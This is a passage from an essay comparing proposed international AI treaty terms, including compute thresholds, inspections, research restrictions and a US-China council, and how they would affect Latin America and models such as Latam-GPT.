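| Ban on the largest training runs | Many would accept it | Acceptable if it binds the United States and China first |
| Inspection of large computing sites | Accept | Accept if the region has its own inspectors |
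| Restrictions on AI research | Divided | Refuse |
| Council of the United States and China | Accept as the price of agreement | Refuse without a vote |
| Sanctions and disruption | Accept as a last resort | Refuse |

The council resembles the arrangement Araújo Castro criticised in the nuclear treaty. Scher and colleagues expect other countries to join for security and access to AI infrastructure, or under pressure if necessary. They would add council members with significant power or leverage over AI, which few Latin American countries have. Their treaty is fairer than the nuclear one in that the United States and China would also have to stop, but both would keep the models they had already trained, and therefore their lead.

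The restrictions on research raise a different fear, that governments could abuse their power to interview scientists and track the thousands, or perhaps tens of thousands, of people able to advance the field. In 1966 Argentina's military government sent police to beat professors and students at the University of Buenos Aires, and many scientists left the country. Scher and colleagues admit that such abuse is possible, but answer that without a treaty, between one and ten people might control superintelligence, which would be a far greater concentration of power. Their answer assumes that superintelligence is close and that somebody could control it.

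A higher compute limit would remove some of the conflict. Two of the other proposals, one of them by Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, start regulation at 10^25 operations and the ban at 10^27. Latam-GPT would fall below both thresholds, even counting the original training of Llama. Inspectors from Latin America could check the region's larger computing sites, as Argentina and Brazil check each other's nuclear material.

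But a higher limit would become less safe over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a training run of 10^25 operations four years from now would achieve what takes 8 × 10^26 today. Governments that wanted to leave room for Latin American models would eventually have to lower the limit, restrict research or accept more of the risk.
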